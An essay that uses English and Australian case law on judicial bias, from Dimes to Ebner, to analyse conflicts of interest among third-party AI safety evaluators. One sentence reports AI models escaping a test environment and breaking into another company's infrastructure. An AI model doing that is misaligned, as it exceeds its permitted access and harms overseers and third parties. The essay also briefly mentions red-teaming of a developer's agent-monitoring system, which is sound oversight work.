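# Imputed Bias in English Law and Conflicts of Interest among AI Safety Evaluators: From Dimes to Pinochet

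## What AI safety evaluators do, and what English law means by bias

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's systems or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. Developers are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build advanced AI systems. Evaluators often have ties to developers. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer, or the evaluator may take the developer's money, need its permission to access the models, or share a funder or director with it. When should such a tie disqualify an evaluator, even if its people are honest?

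English law requires a judge with a stake in the outcome of a case to stand down, and courts do not ask whether the stake affected the decision. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, applied that rule in *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) to a judge who owned shares in a party. In *Pinochet (No 2)* (1999), it extended the rule to a judge linked to a campaigning organisation.

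None of this law binds AI evaluators, so no English judge will set aside a private evaluator's report because its author held stock in the developer. The law is still a useful model, because judges have had to decide for more than 150 years which ties disqualify a decision-maker and what happens when the only person with the power to decide has a disqualifying tie.

### What evaluators test, and when

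*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides outside assessment of AI into evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring a property of a model or of the company that runs it, while verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Most current work is evaluation, partly because developers have seldom made safety claims precise enough to verify.

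An evaluator might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it tends to deceive its users. Some evaluators test safeguards instead, by trying to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A few have reviewed a developer's own written risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, describes a similar division of work in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Developers first assess what a model can do and then assess the measures meant to contain it, and outsiders can support both stages by confirming safety claims, supplementing the company's expertise and adding independence of method. A tie that weakens an evaluator's independence therefore undermines one of the developers' own stated reasons for using outsiders.

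Most of this testing happens shortly before a model's launch. The evaluator receives access to a near-final version through an API, a software interface that lets it send the model questions and read the answers but see little of what goes on inside. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have rarely had such access more than a few weeks before launch and often have only days to work, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. The results cover only the version tested, and developers go on changing their systems after release, often without giving outsiders a chance to test the new version.

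Evaluators began to get deeper access to developers in 2026, through embedded assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines these as assessments in which evaluators have roughly an employee's access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In July and August METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI, after the company's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more of these visits.

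Embedded evaluators can learn things that nobody could learn through an API, but they also need far more from the company they examine. At OpenAI they could not query the model involved in the incident or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Evaluators' findings matter to people who cannot check them. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers, who all need to know whether a company's promised safeguards exist. Regulators have also begun to rely on outside assessors. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance with its terms every year.

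The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. It values evaluations as a check on companies' claims, and says much of their legitimacy comes from the evaluator's independence and freedom from conflicts of interest. The evaluator's standing matters a good deal because outsiders usually cannot repeat the test. The contracts are confidential, and published reports often leave out details of method.

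### A small field and its money

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less. These figures are approximate and come from public information. The private groups also specialise, Apollo Research in deception by AI systems and SecureBio in biological risks, so very few outsiders may be qualified to evaluate any one danger.

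Developers do most of the testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks. Of the 519 evaluations it found, 68% were internal. Among the external evaluations, the same organisations evaluate models from several developers, and some receive funding from a developer whose models they help to evaluate.

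Philanthropy, developers and governments fund outside evaluations. Private evaluators rely mostly on the first two, in varying proportions. They have few funders, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found the funding more concentrated than chance would produce, though it could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Small size makes the problem worse, because losing one client or grant can hurt an organisation with twenty employees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as vulnerable in this way to the companies whose products they evaluate.

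In an auditee-pays model, the organisation being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who compete for such contracts may favour the client, consciously or not. They do not recommend another model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. METR takes no fee but still needs developers' cooperation, and any evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that controls it. These incentives explain why an evaluator might soften a finding, but they do not show whether any evaluator has.

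### Actual, apparent and imputed bias

English law on bias also deals with cases where a person's incentive is known but its effect on their judgement is not. It recognises three kinds of bias, which differ mainly in what the person objecting has to prove.

Actual bias exists when prejudice for or against a party influences the decision. Findings of it are very rare. The Court of Appeal said in *Locabail (UK) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999) that it trusted this was because such bias seldom exists, but acknowledged that such bias is also very hard to prove, since nobody may question a judge about the outside influences on his mind. A litigant who had to prove actual bias would therefore nearly always lose, even in some cases where the bias was real.

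Apparent bias requires less proof. The modern test comes from *Porter v Magill* (2001), a House of Lords case about the impartiality of an auditor, John Magill. He had examined the accounts of Westminster City Council, whose Conservative leaders had increased sales of council homes in marginal wards because they believed owner-occupiers were more likely to vote for them. Magill certified that three councillors and three officers had cost the council about £31 million through wilful misconduct and had to repay it. The Audit Commission, a body separate from the council, had appointed him under statute. In January 1994, well before his final decision, he announced provisional findings at a televised press conference, with a stack of ring binders bearing his firm's name on the desk and a security guard apparently protecting them. The council's former leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and her deputy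 argued that this showed he was biased.

Lord Hope asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer, after considering the facts, would see a real possibility of bias. English courts had previously asked whether they themselves saw a "real danger" of bias, and Australia's High Court had objected that this gave too little weight to public perception. The challenge to Magill failed under the new test. Lord Hope called the press conference an error of judgment and an exercise in self-promotion, but Magill had stressed that his findings were provisional, and he later dropped the accusation against three people he had been minded to blame. Lord Hope gave no weight to Magill's own assurances that he was unbiased, saying that such protestations were "unlikely to be helpful". An AI safety evaluator that answers a question about its funding by asserting its integrity is offering the same sort of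 evidence.

Later cases have described the observer in more detail, and *Recusal of Judges in Civil Litigation* (Gullick, 2022), a barrister's guide, summarises them. The observer is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, reads the article as well as the headline, and waits to understand both sides. He may know facts that have never become public. He has the necessary detachment, which the litigant making the complaint lacks. He needs more than a bare possibility of bias, though the bias may be subconscious.

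Imputed bias applies when a judge has an interest in the outcome. The Court of Appeal explained that bias is then "effectively presumed", with no need for an observer. The judge is automatically disqualified and must stand down, or a higher court can set the decision aside. The interest may be pecuniary (a stake in money or property) or non-pecuniary (a stake in a result for the sake of a cause). The outcome must be realistically capable of affecting that interest, so a mere link with one of the parties does not count. Gullick points out that a judge is disqualified even if he does not know about his interest. His knowledge does matter for apparent bias, since a fact he was unaware of cannot have swayed him.

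Suppose that someone sues a listed company for a very large sum, and that three judges are available.

- The first owns enough of the company's shares for a heavy award to cut their value. This is imputed bias, and he cannot sit.
- The second is an old friend of one of the directors. Friendship gives him no stake in the result, so the question is one of apparent bias, and the answer depends on the facts.
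- The third announces before the hearing that he will find for the company whatever the evidence. This is actual bias, with the rare advantage that he has supplied the proof.

Friendships are hard cases, and courts have disqualified the decision-maker in some but not others. In *Morrison v AWG Group* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a judge should have stood down because he had known a director of the defendant company for 30 years. The company had decided not to call the director as a witness, but the conduct of the committee that the director chaired might still have come into dispute. In *R (Shaw) v HM Coroner* (2013), a coroner who was a friend of a hospital's chief executive could properly hold an inquest into a death there because the inquest concerned the medical staff, not the chief executive's own actions.

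On the standard view, the law presumes bias even when the judge may be perfectly fair because its main aim is to protect public confidence in the courts. Whether the judge's interest did any harm in the particular case is secondary. Lakin, in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, wants to reverse that order. The standard view is attractive for evaluators because so much of the value of their work depends on other people's willingness to rely on it. Its drawback is that a rule that protects confidence will sometimes exclude an assessor who would have reached the right answer.

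Recusal means standing down because of an interest or a link. Once an objector has established the relevant kind of bias, the court disregards the delay and expense of finding another judge. Courts are also wary of judges who step aside too easily. In *Triodos Bank v Dobbs* (2001), Lord Justice Chadwick observed that if criticism alone were enough to require recusal, litigants could choose their judge by criticising all the others. A developer facing a demanding evaluator could try the same tactic.

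A decision-maker with a disqualifying interest can still act in cases of waiver or necessity. Waiver is a party's free and informed choice not to object to the interest. Necessity applies when nobody else has the power to act. This exception seldom comes up in a court system with many judges, but people could be tempted to invoke it often in a field of a few hundred specialists.

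## Dimes v Grand Junction Canal (1852): a judge who owned shares in a party

A dispute over less than four acres of land in Hertfordshire led to both the leading decision on judges' financial interests and a full statement of the necessity exception. Dimes, who started the dispute, succeeded in his argument about bias but lost the case.

### The canal and the shares

In 1797 the Grand Junction Canal Company paid £308 10s for small pieces of four fields in the manor of Rickmansworth. The seller, Joseph Skidmore, held the fields as copyhold, which made him a tenant of the lord of the manor, whose court kept the roll of tenants. The company built its canal across them and, according to the law report of *William Dimes* in the House of Lords, nobody disturbed it for more than thirty years.

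William Dimes bought the manor in 1831. Stephen Sedley, who sat in the Court of Appeal, described him in the London Review of Books as a litigious solicitor who had bought land to hold the canal company to ransom. When Skidmore died in 1835, nobody appeared at the manor court to take his place on the roll, so Dimes ordered his bailiff to seize the land and sued the company for possession. He lost at trial in 1836 but won in 1838, when a higher court held that the 1797 deed had given the company only an equitable interest, meaning that it was entitled to the benefit of the land but someone else held the legal title. Dimes then put a bar across the canal and threw in a large quantity of bricks.

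The company turned to the Court of Chancery, which dealt with equitable interests. The Vice-Chancellor, a judge of that court, ordered Dimes to stop interfering with the canal. Dimes appealed to Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor and head of the court, who affirmed the order.

Cottenham owned shares in the company. The law report puts his holding at several thousand pounds, and Sedley calls it "quite substantial". Dimes had not known about it, and Lord Goff said in the House of Lords in 1999 that Cottenham had forgotten it.

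When the shares came to light, Dimes applied to have Cottenham's order discharged. Cottenham passed the application to Lord Langdale, the Master of the Rolls, who refused it in May 1849 and made Dimes pay the costs. The summary of the case Langdale decided, *The Grand Junction Canal Company v Dimes*, lists what followed. Dimes brought 15 actions for trespass after the court had told him to let the boats through, and the company asked for another injunction to stop the actions. He went to prison for breaching an injunction. He sued Cottenham personally, and he argued that the warrant for his imprisonment was invalid because someone had endorsed it with the letters "CC". In February 1850 he raised the shareholding again, and this time Cottenham heard the application himself, with the Master of the Rolls sitting beside him to concur. It also failed.

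### The decision of the House of Lords

Dimes reached the House of Lords in June 1852. The House consulted the judges, who advised that Cottenham's interest in the suit had disqualified him, and it unanimously accepted their advice. As Lord Browne-Wilkinson pointed out in the House of Lords in 1999, nobody asked whether a reasonable man would have thought Cottenham biased, or how he had come to hear the appeal.

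In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others*, Lord Campbell, the Chief Justice of the Queen's Bench, said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree". The order still had to be set aside. Campbell thought it vital to keep the maxim that no man may be a judge in his own cause. He read "his own cause" to include any case in which the judge has an interest, even if he is not a party.

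Campbell also had a practical reason for setting the order aside. His own court had "again and again" set aside decisions of lower tribunals in which someone with an interest had taken part. He expected those tribunals to be more careful once they heard that the highest court in the country had set aside a Lord Chancellor's order on the same ground. They should avoid both being influenced by their interests and appearing to be. This reasoning does not depend on Cottenham having done anything wrong, which explains why Campbell could praise him and overrule him in the same speech.

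The House treated Cottenham's order as voidable, not void. A voidable order binds people until a court sets it aside, whereas they can ignore a void order because it never has legal force. Dimes therefore could not decide for himself that the Lord Chancellor's order did not count. Treating the order as voidable also leaves room for waiver, because a party who learns of the judge's interest and is content with the result can leave the order in place. Sedley writes that a financial interest makes a decision void, but the word is "voidable" in both the law report of *Dimes* and Lord Buckmaster's 1919 speech on the same rule.

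The House then considered the Vice-Chancellor's decree. During the argument, the new Lord Chancellor restated the case against Dimes, which was that Cottenham's ruling had left the decree unchanged, so Dimes had nothing to complain of. This did not save Cottenham's ruling, but it was fair to say that Dimes had nothing to gain from overturning it. No one complained that the Vice-Chancellor owned shares. The House held that he was subordinate to the Lord Chancellor but not dependent on him, so Cottenham's interest did not affect the Vice-Chancellor's decree.

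Three days later the House considered that decree on its merits, in *Dimes v The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal and Others*, and confirmed it. The Act under which Skidmore had conveyed the land posed a real difficulty, but the Vice-Chancellor had interpreted it correctly, so Cottenham had been right to affirm him. Sedley reports that the company eventually paid Dimes £700 to end the dispute, more than twice what it had paid for the land.

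Cottenham's disqualification meant he had no authority to decide the appeal, but it did not settle whether he had decided it correctly. Similarly, if an evaluator turned out to have a stake in a developer, that would be a good reason to have somebody else repeat the test, but not evidence that the model was dangerous.

### The Lord Chancellor's signature and the necessity exception

Nobody could appeal to the House of Lords from the Vice-Chancellor's decree until it was enrolled, or formally entered in the court's records, and only the Lord Chancellor could enrol it. If Cottenham's shares had disqualified him from every act in the case, his enrolment would have had no effect, and Dimes, whom the rule against bias was supposed to protect, could not have appealed.

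Langdale had considered this problem in 1849. He began with a strict version of the rule, under which a judge with a personal interest should not hear the case, make an order in it or do any other judicial act, either himself or through a deputy. He counted signing a subordinate judge's decree as a judicial act, so Cottenham could not avoid the rule by calling his signature a formality. But Langdale held that if only one judge has the power to perform an act, and justice would fail without it, that judge must perform it, however large his interest.

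Under this exception, the judge's duty to act extends only as far as the necessity does, and an interested judge ought to refuse to act if another judge has the same jurisdiction. Langdale considered whether an existing procedure would avoid the difficulty. When the Lord Chancellor was a party to a suit, the claimant addressed the claim to the Crown and the Master of the Rolls heard it. Langdale thought this procedure was unavailable when the Lord Chancellor merely held shares in a company that was a party. Since appeals from the Vice-Chancellor went only to the Lord Chancellor, Langdale concluded that Cottenham's order should stand.

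Sedley says that Langdale avoided the issue. The House of Lords allowed necessity a much smaller role. It held that Cottenham's enrolment of the decree was valid for the purpose of bringing the appeal to the Lords, but it set aside his decision on the earlier appeal from the Vice-Chancellor. The two results are consistent given what justice required of him. The Vice-Chancellor's decree could go to the House of Lords once it had been enrolled, so Dimes needed Cottenham to sign the enrolment but not to decide the earlier appeal.

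An evaluator relying on this exception would have to meet the same conditions. Cottenham could sign because the law gave the power to nobody else, so being the best qualified person for the job would not be enough. If only one specialist could run a particular test, and that specialist had a conflict, necessity would at most justify letting them run it. Someone else could still interpret the results and decide what to publish.

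### Sellar v Highland Railway (1919): the rule in a private arbitration

Judges continued to apply the rule to themselves. In 1858 Lord Wensleydale told the House of Lords that he held shares in a railway company whose appeal he was about to decide. Counsel did not object to his staying, and the Lord Chancellor regretted that he had to go, but Lord Wensleydale withdrew anyway.

*Sellar v Highland Railway Co* (1919) concerned arbiters rather than judges. The owners of some fishings in Scotland and the railway had referred a dispute to arbitration, and each side nominated an arbiter. The two disagreed, so the matter passed to an oversman, or umpire, who issued proposed findings. Sellar, on the fishery side, then discovered that the arbiter nominated by the railway owned £3,700 of its ordinary stock, and announced that he would not accept the award.

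The House of Lords followed *Dimes* and held that Sellar could have the award set aside. Lord Hope later described the arbiter's holding as "a small number" of shares. It may have been a small proportion of the railway's capital, but £3,700 was a lot of money for one person in 1919.

The award was set aside even though the oversman had made it, not the arbiter who held stock. In *Dimes*, by contrast, the Vice-Chancellor's decree survived Cottenham's disqualification. The order of events most likely explains the difference. The Vice-Chancellor had reached his decision before Cottenham was involved, and his authority came from statute. The oversman had a case to decide only because the two arbiters had failed to agree, and one of them should not have been sitting. For an AI evaluation, this suggests asking when an interested person took part as well as whether they signed the final report,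 because someone who chose or ran the tests could affect everything that came afterwards.

Sellar also wanted the railway to repay what he had spent on the useless arbitration, but he lost this claim. The House found that no contract obliged the railway to appoint an arbiter to whom nobody could object, and no statute required it to search its share register for the arbiter's name. It added that the damages would have been too remote even if the railway had breached a duty. Sellar therefore had to bear his own wasted costs, although he had done nothing wrong and the railway could have found the problem in its own records. An agreement to evaluate an AI system could easily settle this by specifying who must check for shareholdings before the work starts and who pays if they do not.

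### The case for not asking whether the interest mattered

Lawyers usually defend this rule on the grounds that a judge's motives are hard to prove, that inquiring into them is expensive, and that the public would lose confidence if an interested judge's decision stood. Each of these reasons has some merit, but not all of them support a rule as strict as the one in *Dimes*.

Motive is difficult to prove, because a judge who remembered his shares could say that he had forgotten them, and nobody could contradict him. James Madison wrote in 1787 that a man's interest in his own cause would certainly bias his judgment. That is easy to believe of the American mayor Sedley describes, whose town received the fines he imposed as a judge, but harder to believe of Cottenham, and Campbell expressly refused to believe it of him. Sedley adds that a judge anxious not to show favour may lean too far the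 other way. Because an interest can distort a decision in either direction, a later court could not correct for it by giving the losing side the benefit of the doubt.

All this is a good reason not to make litigants prove actual bias, but the test of apparent bias does not require that either. A court could apply that test to the judge's shares by considering their value and how the case was likely to affect them. Anyone who prefers automatic disqualification has to show why applying the test would be worse.

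Lord Goff said in *R v Gough* (1993) that if a decision stands despite the judge's financial interest in the outcome, confidence in the administration of justice must inevitably be shaken. He offered no evidence for this, and the effect probably depends on the size of the interest. Cottenham's several thousand pounds would have bothered most people in 1852, though a holding worth a few pounds might not have. Because his stake was large, *Dimes* did not have to settle whether a small one would disqualify a judge. Mr Justice Blackburn said in 1866 that any direct financial interest does, "however small", but later courts have cut back the rule for trivial holdings.

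Waiver causes more trouble for the argument from confidence. Lord Buckmaster said in *Sellar* that when a judge discloses shares, counsel on both sides commonly agree to carry on. If the shareholding itself destroyed the public's confidence, the barristers' agreement could not restore it. The best reply is that confidence suffers mainly when the interest is kept secret. People may reasonably trust a decision if the litigants, who had the most to lose, knew about the interest beforehand and did not mind. On that view, the rule mainly gives judges a strong incentive to disclose, since a judge who keeps quiet risks having the whole case heard again. The case for excluding a judge who has disclosed a small holding is weaker.

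The argument from cost is stronger, at least in courts, because a rule that people can apply to themselves in advance saves a good deal of argument afterwards. Sedley discusses a 2009 decision in which the United States Supreme Court ruled, by one vote, that a judge should not have heard a coal company's appeal after its chairman had contributed $3 million in support of his election. Justice Scalia, dissenting, predicted that "many billable hours" would go into arguments about when such support was too much. Whether a judge owns shares in a party is a much simpler question, and he can answer it before the hearing. Lord Hope said in 1999 that no civil court in the United Kingdom had had a decision set aside that century for breach of the rule, because judges understood it so well and observed it so consistently. Some shareholdings may have gone undiscovered, however.

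A strict rule on shares is practical only if someone else can do the work. Buckmaster admitted that the rule would become "increasingly irksome" as more people came to own shares in large companies, but he thought the inconvenience well worth bearing. In 1980 Sedley, then a barrister, argued an appeal against Shell and BP about the lead in their petrol. The court's registrar could not find three judges without shares in either company, so two of the three who heard the appeal were shareholders. Judges of the Court of Appeal were at least all qualified to hear the same cases. AI evaluators are not all qualified to assess the same dangers, so a strict rule could much sooner leave no one eligible to assess a particular danger.

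## Locabail, Ebner and evaluators who own shares in a developer

By the end of the twentieth century, the rule from *Dimes* had become awkward. Taken literally, Mr Justice Blackburn's "however small" would stop a judge with one share in a bank from hearing any claim against it, though hardly any judgment could change that share's price by a penny. The English and Australian courts addressed this problem within thirteen months of each other. England kept automatic disqualification but narrowed the interests that trigger it, while Australia abandoned it and applied its general test of apparent bias to judges' shares. The choice between these approaches matters for AI evaluation because, as Brundage and colleagues note, many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it.

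### Locabail (1999): could the case affect the judge's money?

Three of England's most senior judges decided *Locabail* in November 1999: Lord Bingham, Lord Woolf and Sir Richard Scott (O'Hanlon, 1999, *Tuesday Law Report*). They considered five applications about when a judge must stand down.

*Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd (1999)*, a summary of the judgment by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, gives the Court of Appeal's question as whether the outcome of a case could "realistically and directly" affect the judge's interest. If a judge has relatively few shares in a large company, the answer is often no, because the sum in dispute is too small to change the value of his shares or the dividend he expects. He then has no interest in the outcome, even though he owns shares in one of the parties.

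The Court of Appeal dealt separately with judges who have only a tiny interest in the outcome. Suppose a judge owns ten shares in a small firm, and the price of each would fall from £3 to £2 if the firm lost the case. The judge would then lose £10. The court accepted an exception for trivial interests, which courts in England, South Africa and New Zealand had already begun to recognise. The exception applies only if the possible effect is so small that it could not influence the judge's decision either way, and any doubt counts in favour of disqualification.

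The rule in *Dimes* was supposed to avoid the question of whether money had influenced a judge. The exception for trivial interests brings back a weaker form of that question. To call £10 trivial, a court must decide how much money could influence a judge, though not whether it influenced this one. Resolving doubt in favour of disqualification keeps the inquiry short, since a sum that people can seriously argue about is probably not trivial.

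One of the five applications came from a gambler named O'Callaghan, who had been campaigning against the bookmaker Coral since it refused to pay out on a large bet. He challenged the renewal of Coral's permit, and Mr Justice Dyson refused him an extension of time. O'Callaghan then discovered that the judge was a non-executive director of his family's property company, and that Coral was one of its tenants. By the time the case reached Dyson, only £5,000 in costs remained in dispute. According to Maitland Chambers, the court held that the judge had no more than a "nominal and indirect" interest, so the automatic rule did not apply. A landlord has some reason to want its tenants to prosper, but £5,000 was too little to affect Coral's ability to pay its rent.

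The application that gave the case its name concerned a solicitor who sat as a deputy judge. A partner in a law firm is legally responsible for what his partners do, owes duties to clients he may never have met, and normally shares in the profits those clients bring in. Mrs Emmanuel, who wanted to appeal against the deputy judge's decision, complained that his firm had a conflict of interest connected with her husband. The court inferred that the deputy judge had searched the firm's records for the parties but not for the husband.

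The court held that *Dimes* did not apply and treated the complaint as one of apparent bias. The complaint failed because the deputy judge had not known about the connection. Mrs Emmanuel had also waived her objection by waiting to see how the case turned out before she pursued it. A share in a firm's profits therefore does not automatically give a partner an interest in everything that happens to the firm's clients. Someone who part-owns an evaluation firm could make the same argument about its other clients, but it would be harder to make about a developer that is paying for the evaluation.

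The court would accept an extension of automatic disqualification only if the principles behind the rule plainly required it, because any extension would prevent judges from considering the facts of the particular case and could cause delay and expense.

### Ebner (2000): one test for every kind of tie

The Court of Appeal had borrowed its approach to small shareholdings from *Clenae v ANZ Banking Group*, which an appeal court in Victoria, Australia, had decided earlier in 1999. The losing side then appealed to the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, which heard the case together with a similar one and decided both in *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). Each challenged judge had an interest in shares in ANZ, a large listed bank.

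In *Ebner*, a man transferred property to his wife before he went bankrupt. She paid $150,000, between a third and a half of what it was said to be worth. The trustee in bankruptcy asked the court to declare the transfer void. ANZ, one of the man's creditors, was not a party but was helping to pay for the case. Justice Goldberg told the parties that a family trust from which he might benefit owned 8,000 to 9,000 ANZ shares. He overruled an objection and heard the case.

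In *Clenae*, ANZ sued the borrowers of a foreign currency loan. The trial lasted 18 days, and Justice Mandie then spent a long time on his judgment. During that time his mother died and left him 2,400 ANZ shares, worth about $27,500 at their highest price. He found for the bank without telling the parties about the shares. ANZ had more than 1,508 million shares in issue, so a million-dollar loss to the bank would have reduced the value of the judge's shares by about $1.60.

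Four of the seven judges wrote a joint judgment, and a fifth agreed with it. They held that Australian law has no separate rule that automatically disqualifies a judge for a direct financial interest. A judge must stand down if a fair-minded lay observer might reasonably fear that the judge might not decide the case impartially.

Anyone who objects to a judge must first identify what might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits, and then explain the logical connection between that thing and the feared departure from the merits. Only then can a court assess whether the fear is reasonable. Saying that the judge has an "interest" is not enough. In *Clenae* the borrowers could point to the judge's shares but could not explain how they might lead to a biased judgment, because a win for the bank would not have made the judge any richer.

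For ordinary holdings in listed companies, the practical test in the joint judgment is whether there is a realistic possibility that the outcome will affect the value of the shares. This is nearly the same question as in *Locabail*. If the answer is no, and the judge has no other tie, he may sit. If it is yes, he is disqualified unless a sufficiently weighty consideration favours his sitting.

The High Court of Australia thought the automatic rule too wide if it caught every direct interest, however small, and too narrow if it covered only direct interests in money, since an indirect interest can do at least as much damage to the appearance of impartiality. The rule was also less clear than its supporters claimed. Judges still disagreed about whether it had an exception for trivial interests, and whether owning shares in a party by itself gave a judge an interest in the outcome. Share ownership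 had also become much more common, because privatisation and the conversion of mutual societies into companies had made many Australians, including judges, small shareholders.

In the joint judgment, the judges maintained that *Dimes* would have been decided the same way under the modern test. Lord Cottenham's holdings, some held as an executor, appear to have made up 0.8% of the canal company's shares. The judges also quoted a chapter published in 1995, four years before *Locabail*, in which Lord Bingham, who later sat in that case, doubted that an English judge would stand down over shares in a party unless the case could have a "more than negligible effect on his fortune". In practice, the two countries were closer than their stated rules suggest.

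Justice Gaudron agreed with the result but would have kept part of the automatic rule. In her view, a fair-minded person might think a judge with a substantial holding too closely associated with the company, even if the case could not affect the share price. She would therefore have disqualified a judge for any holding that could not fairly be called modest.

### Justice Kirby's defence of the automatic rule

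Only Justice Kirby wanted to keep automatic disqualification for every direct financial interest. He agreed that the appeal in *Ebner* should fail, because Goldberg's interest was indirect and trivial, but he would have ordered a new trial in *Clenae*.

He thought the majority had misread *Dimes*. Lord Campbell had said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham. If that was right, a fair-minded observer could not suppose it either, so the House of Lords must have disqualified Cottenham under a rule that did not depend on what observers thought. This is a good point, although Campbell may have said it only out of politeness towards a former Lord Chancellor.

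Kirby also distinguished independence from impartiality. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles everyone to a tribunal that is both. Impartiality concerns how a judge approaches the dispute, and the test of apparent bias protects it. Independence includes independence from the parties, and Kirby thought the financial rule mainly protected this kind of independence. On this view, a judge who owns part of a bank may be fair to the bank's opponents and still not be independent of the bank. The argument also applies to third-party evaluators, who are supposed to be independent of developers as well as fair to them.

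Kirby's practical arguments resemble the case for *Dimes* on grounds of cost, but he added evidence from the United States. Federal judges used to stand down only if their interest was so large that a reasonable person might think it could influence them. Congress found this test too vague and replaced it with a flat prohibition. Judge Richard Posner, whom Kirby quotes, accepted that the prohibition would disqualify judges over sums too small to sway anyone, but thought "occasional silly results may be an acceptable price to pay" for a rule that judges could easily apply. Kirby added that a judge who found the rule inconvenient could sell his shares. He also warned that the courts would look self-interested if they relaxed the rule for themselves after holding company directors to a strict one.

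Kirby's version of the rule excludes indirect, remote and speculative interests, as well as direct interests so trivial that suggesting disqualification would be absurd. The House of Lords had extended automatic disqualification to non-financial interests the year before. Kirby would not have done so, because deciding whether a judge has such an interest takes too much judgement for disqualification to be automatic.

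The retrial Kirby wanted in *Clenae* shows how much hardship a strict rule can cause. The bank's principal witness, whose credibility had been central to the case, had died since the trial. The joint judgment said that a second trial in those circumstances would reduce public confidence in the courts, and that even if the shares had disqualified Mandie, necessity would have allowed him to finish the case. Kirby replied that a retrial was inconvenient but possible, and pointed out that the borrowers had promised not to object to the use of the dead man's evidence. He also noted that the judge's inheritance included an interest in a $200,000 debenture, a loan to a finance company that ANZ owned. Even so, a retrial would have been a heavy burden on both sides when nobody could show that the judge stood to gain anything from his judgment.

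Academic critics have argued for the Australian position. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, treats automatic disqualification as "no more than a specific application of the wider rule against bias" and urges Hong Kong to follow Australia and use a single test for all claims. He sees an advantage in a test based on how a member of the public would see the matter, since the rule exists largely to maintain public confidence.

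But in the same article Groves argues that the fair-minded observer is often a mirage, because judges can give the observer as much or as little knowledge as they like and so apply their own opinions. If he is right, abolishing the automatic rule leaves judges to decide what a reasonable person would think about judges who own shares. A fixed rule also needs interpretation, as *Locabail* shows, but it leaves less room for judges' own opinions.

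It also matters who applies the test. Goldberg himself ruled on the objection to his shares, though the losing party could appeal. The joint judgment considered this the correct practice, but Justice Callinan would have preferred another judge to decide such objections where possible.

### Evaluators and former employees with shares

An evaluator that adopted the Australian test would usually apply it to its own staff, with no court to correct its mistakes. The organisation wants its specialist on the project, and the specialist probably wants to work on it, so both have a reason to conclude that a fair-minded observer would not mind. A fixed rule suits evaluators better, as long as it leaves enough people to do the work.

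The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal of January 2026 says in its main text that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A footnote relaxes this for everyone except lead auditors, because excluding all experts who hold equity could leave too few. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Others working on the audit may own shares in the company if they disclose them.

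An auditor may have an indirect stake in a developer, through units in a fund that has bought the developer's shares or shares in another company that owns part of the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments to such cases, but say that more detailed standards are still needed.

The proposal is more lenient than the English rule. In *Sellar*, one arbiter's railway stock was enough to undo somebody else's award. Under the proposal, a person with a large stake in a developer could design and run the most important test, provided that someone without shares led the audit. Brundage and colleagues recognise a version of this danger, in which the lead auditor is a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. A signature gives the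 lead auditor a reason to check the subcontractor's work, but the check will be weak if only the subcontractor understands that work.

Former employees of developers are the hardest case. They often know more about how the company's systems work than anyone else outside it, and they may have been paid partly in shares. While the company is private, they may be unable to sell those shares at short notice. Even after a flotation, employees often have to keep their shares for some months.

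Suppose a former employee with $2 million of shares in a private developer joins an evaluator that is about to test the developer's next model. Serious findings could lower the share price in the developer's next funding round, and a 5% fall would cost her $100,000. English and Australian courts would both disqualify a judge in her position, even if she would gladly sell the shares but couldn't. If anything, being unable to sell makes the conflict worse, because she cannot avoid the loss if her findings are serious. A promise to give the shares to charity would remove most of her personal gain, but she would presumably still prefer the charity to receive more.

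A former employee who owns shares in the developer could rely on necessity only if nobody else could do the work, and the Australian judges disagreed about how strictly to apply that condition. The joint judgment would have accepted necessity in *Clenae* because a witness had died after testifying and a new judge could not have seen that testimony. Gaudron would have accepted it only if no court could sit without the judge concerned. Neither version would help the former employee much if she can pass on what she knows. She could explain the developer's systems to colleagues who own no shares, and they could design the tests and write the conclusions. Her role would then be closer to a witness's than a judge's. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical remit when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people.

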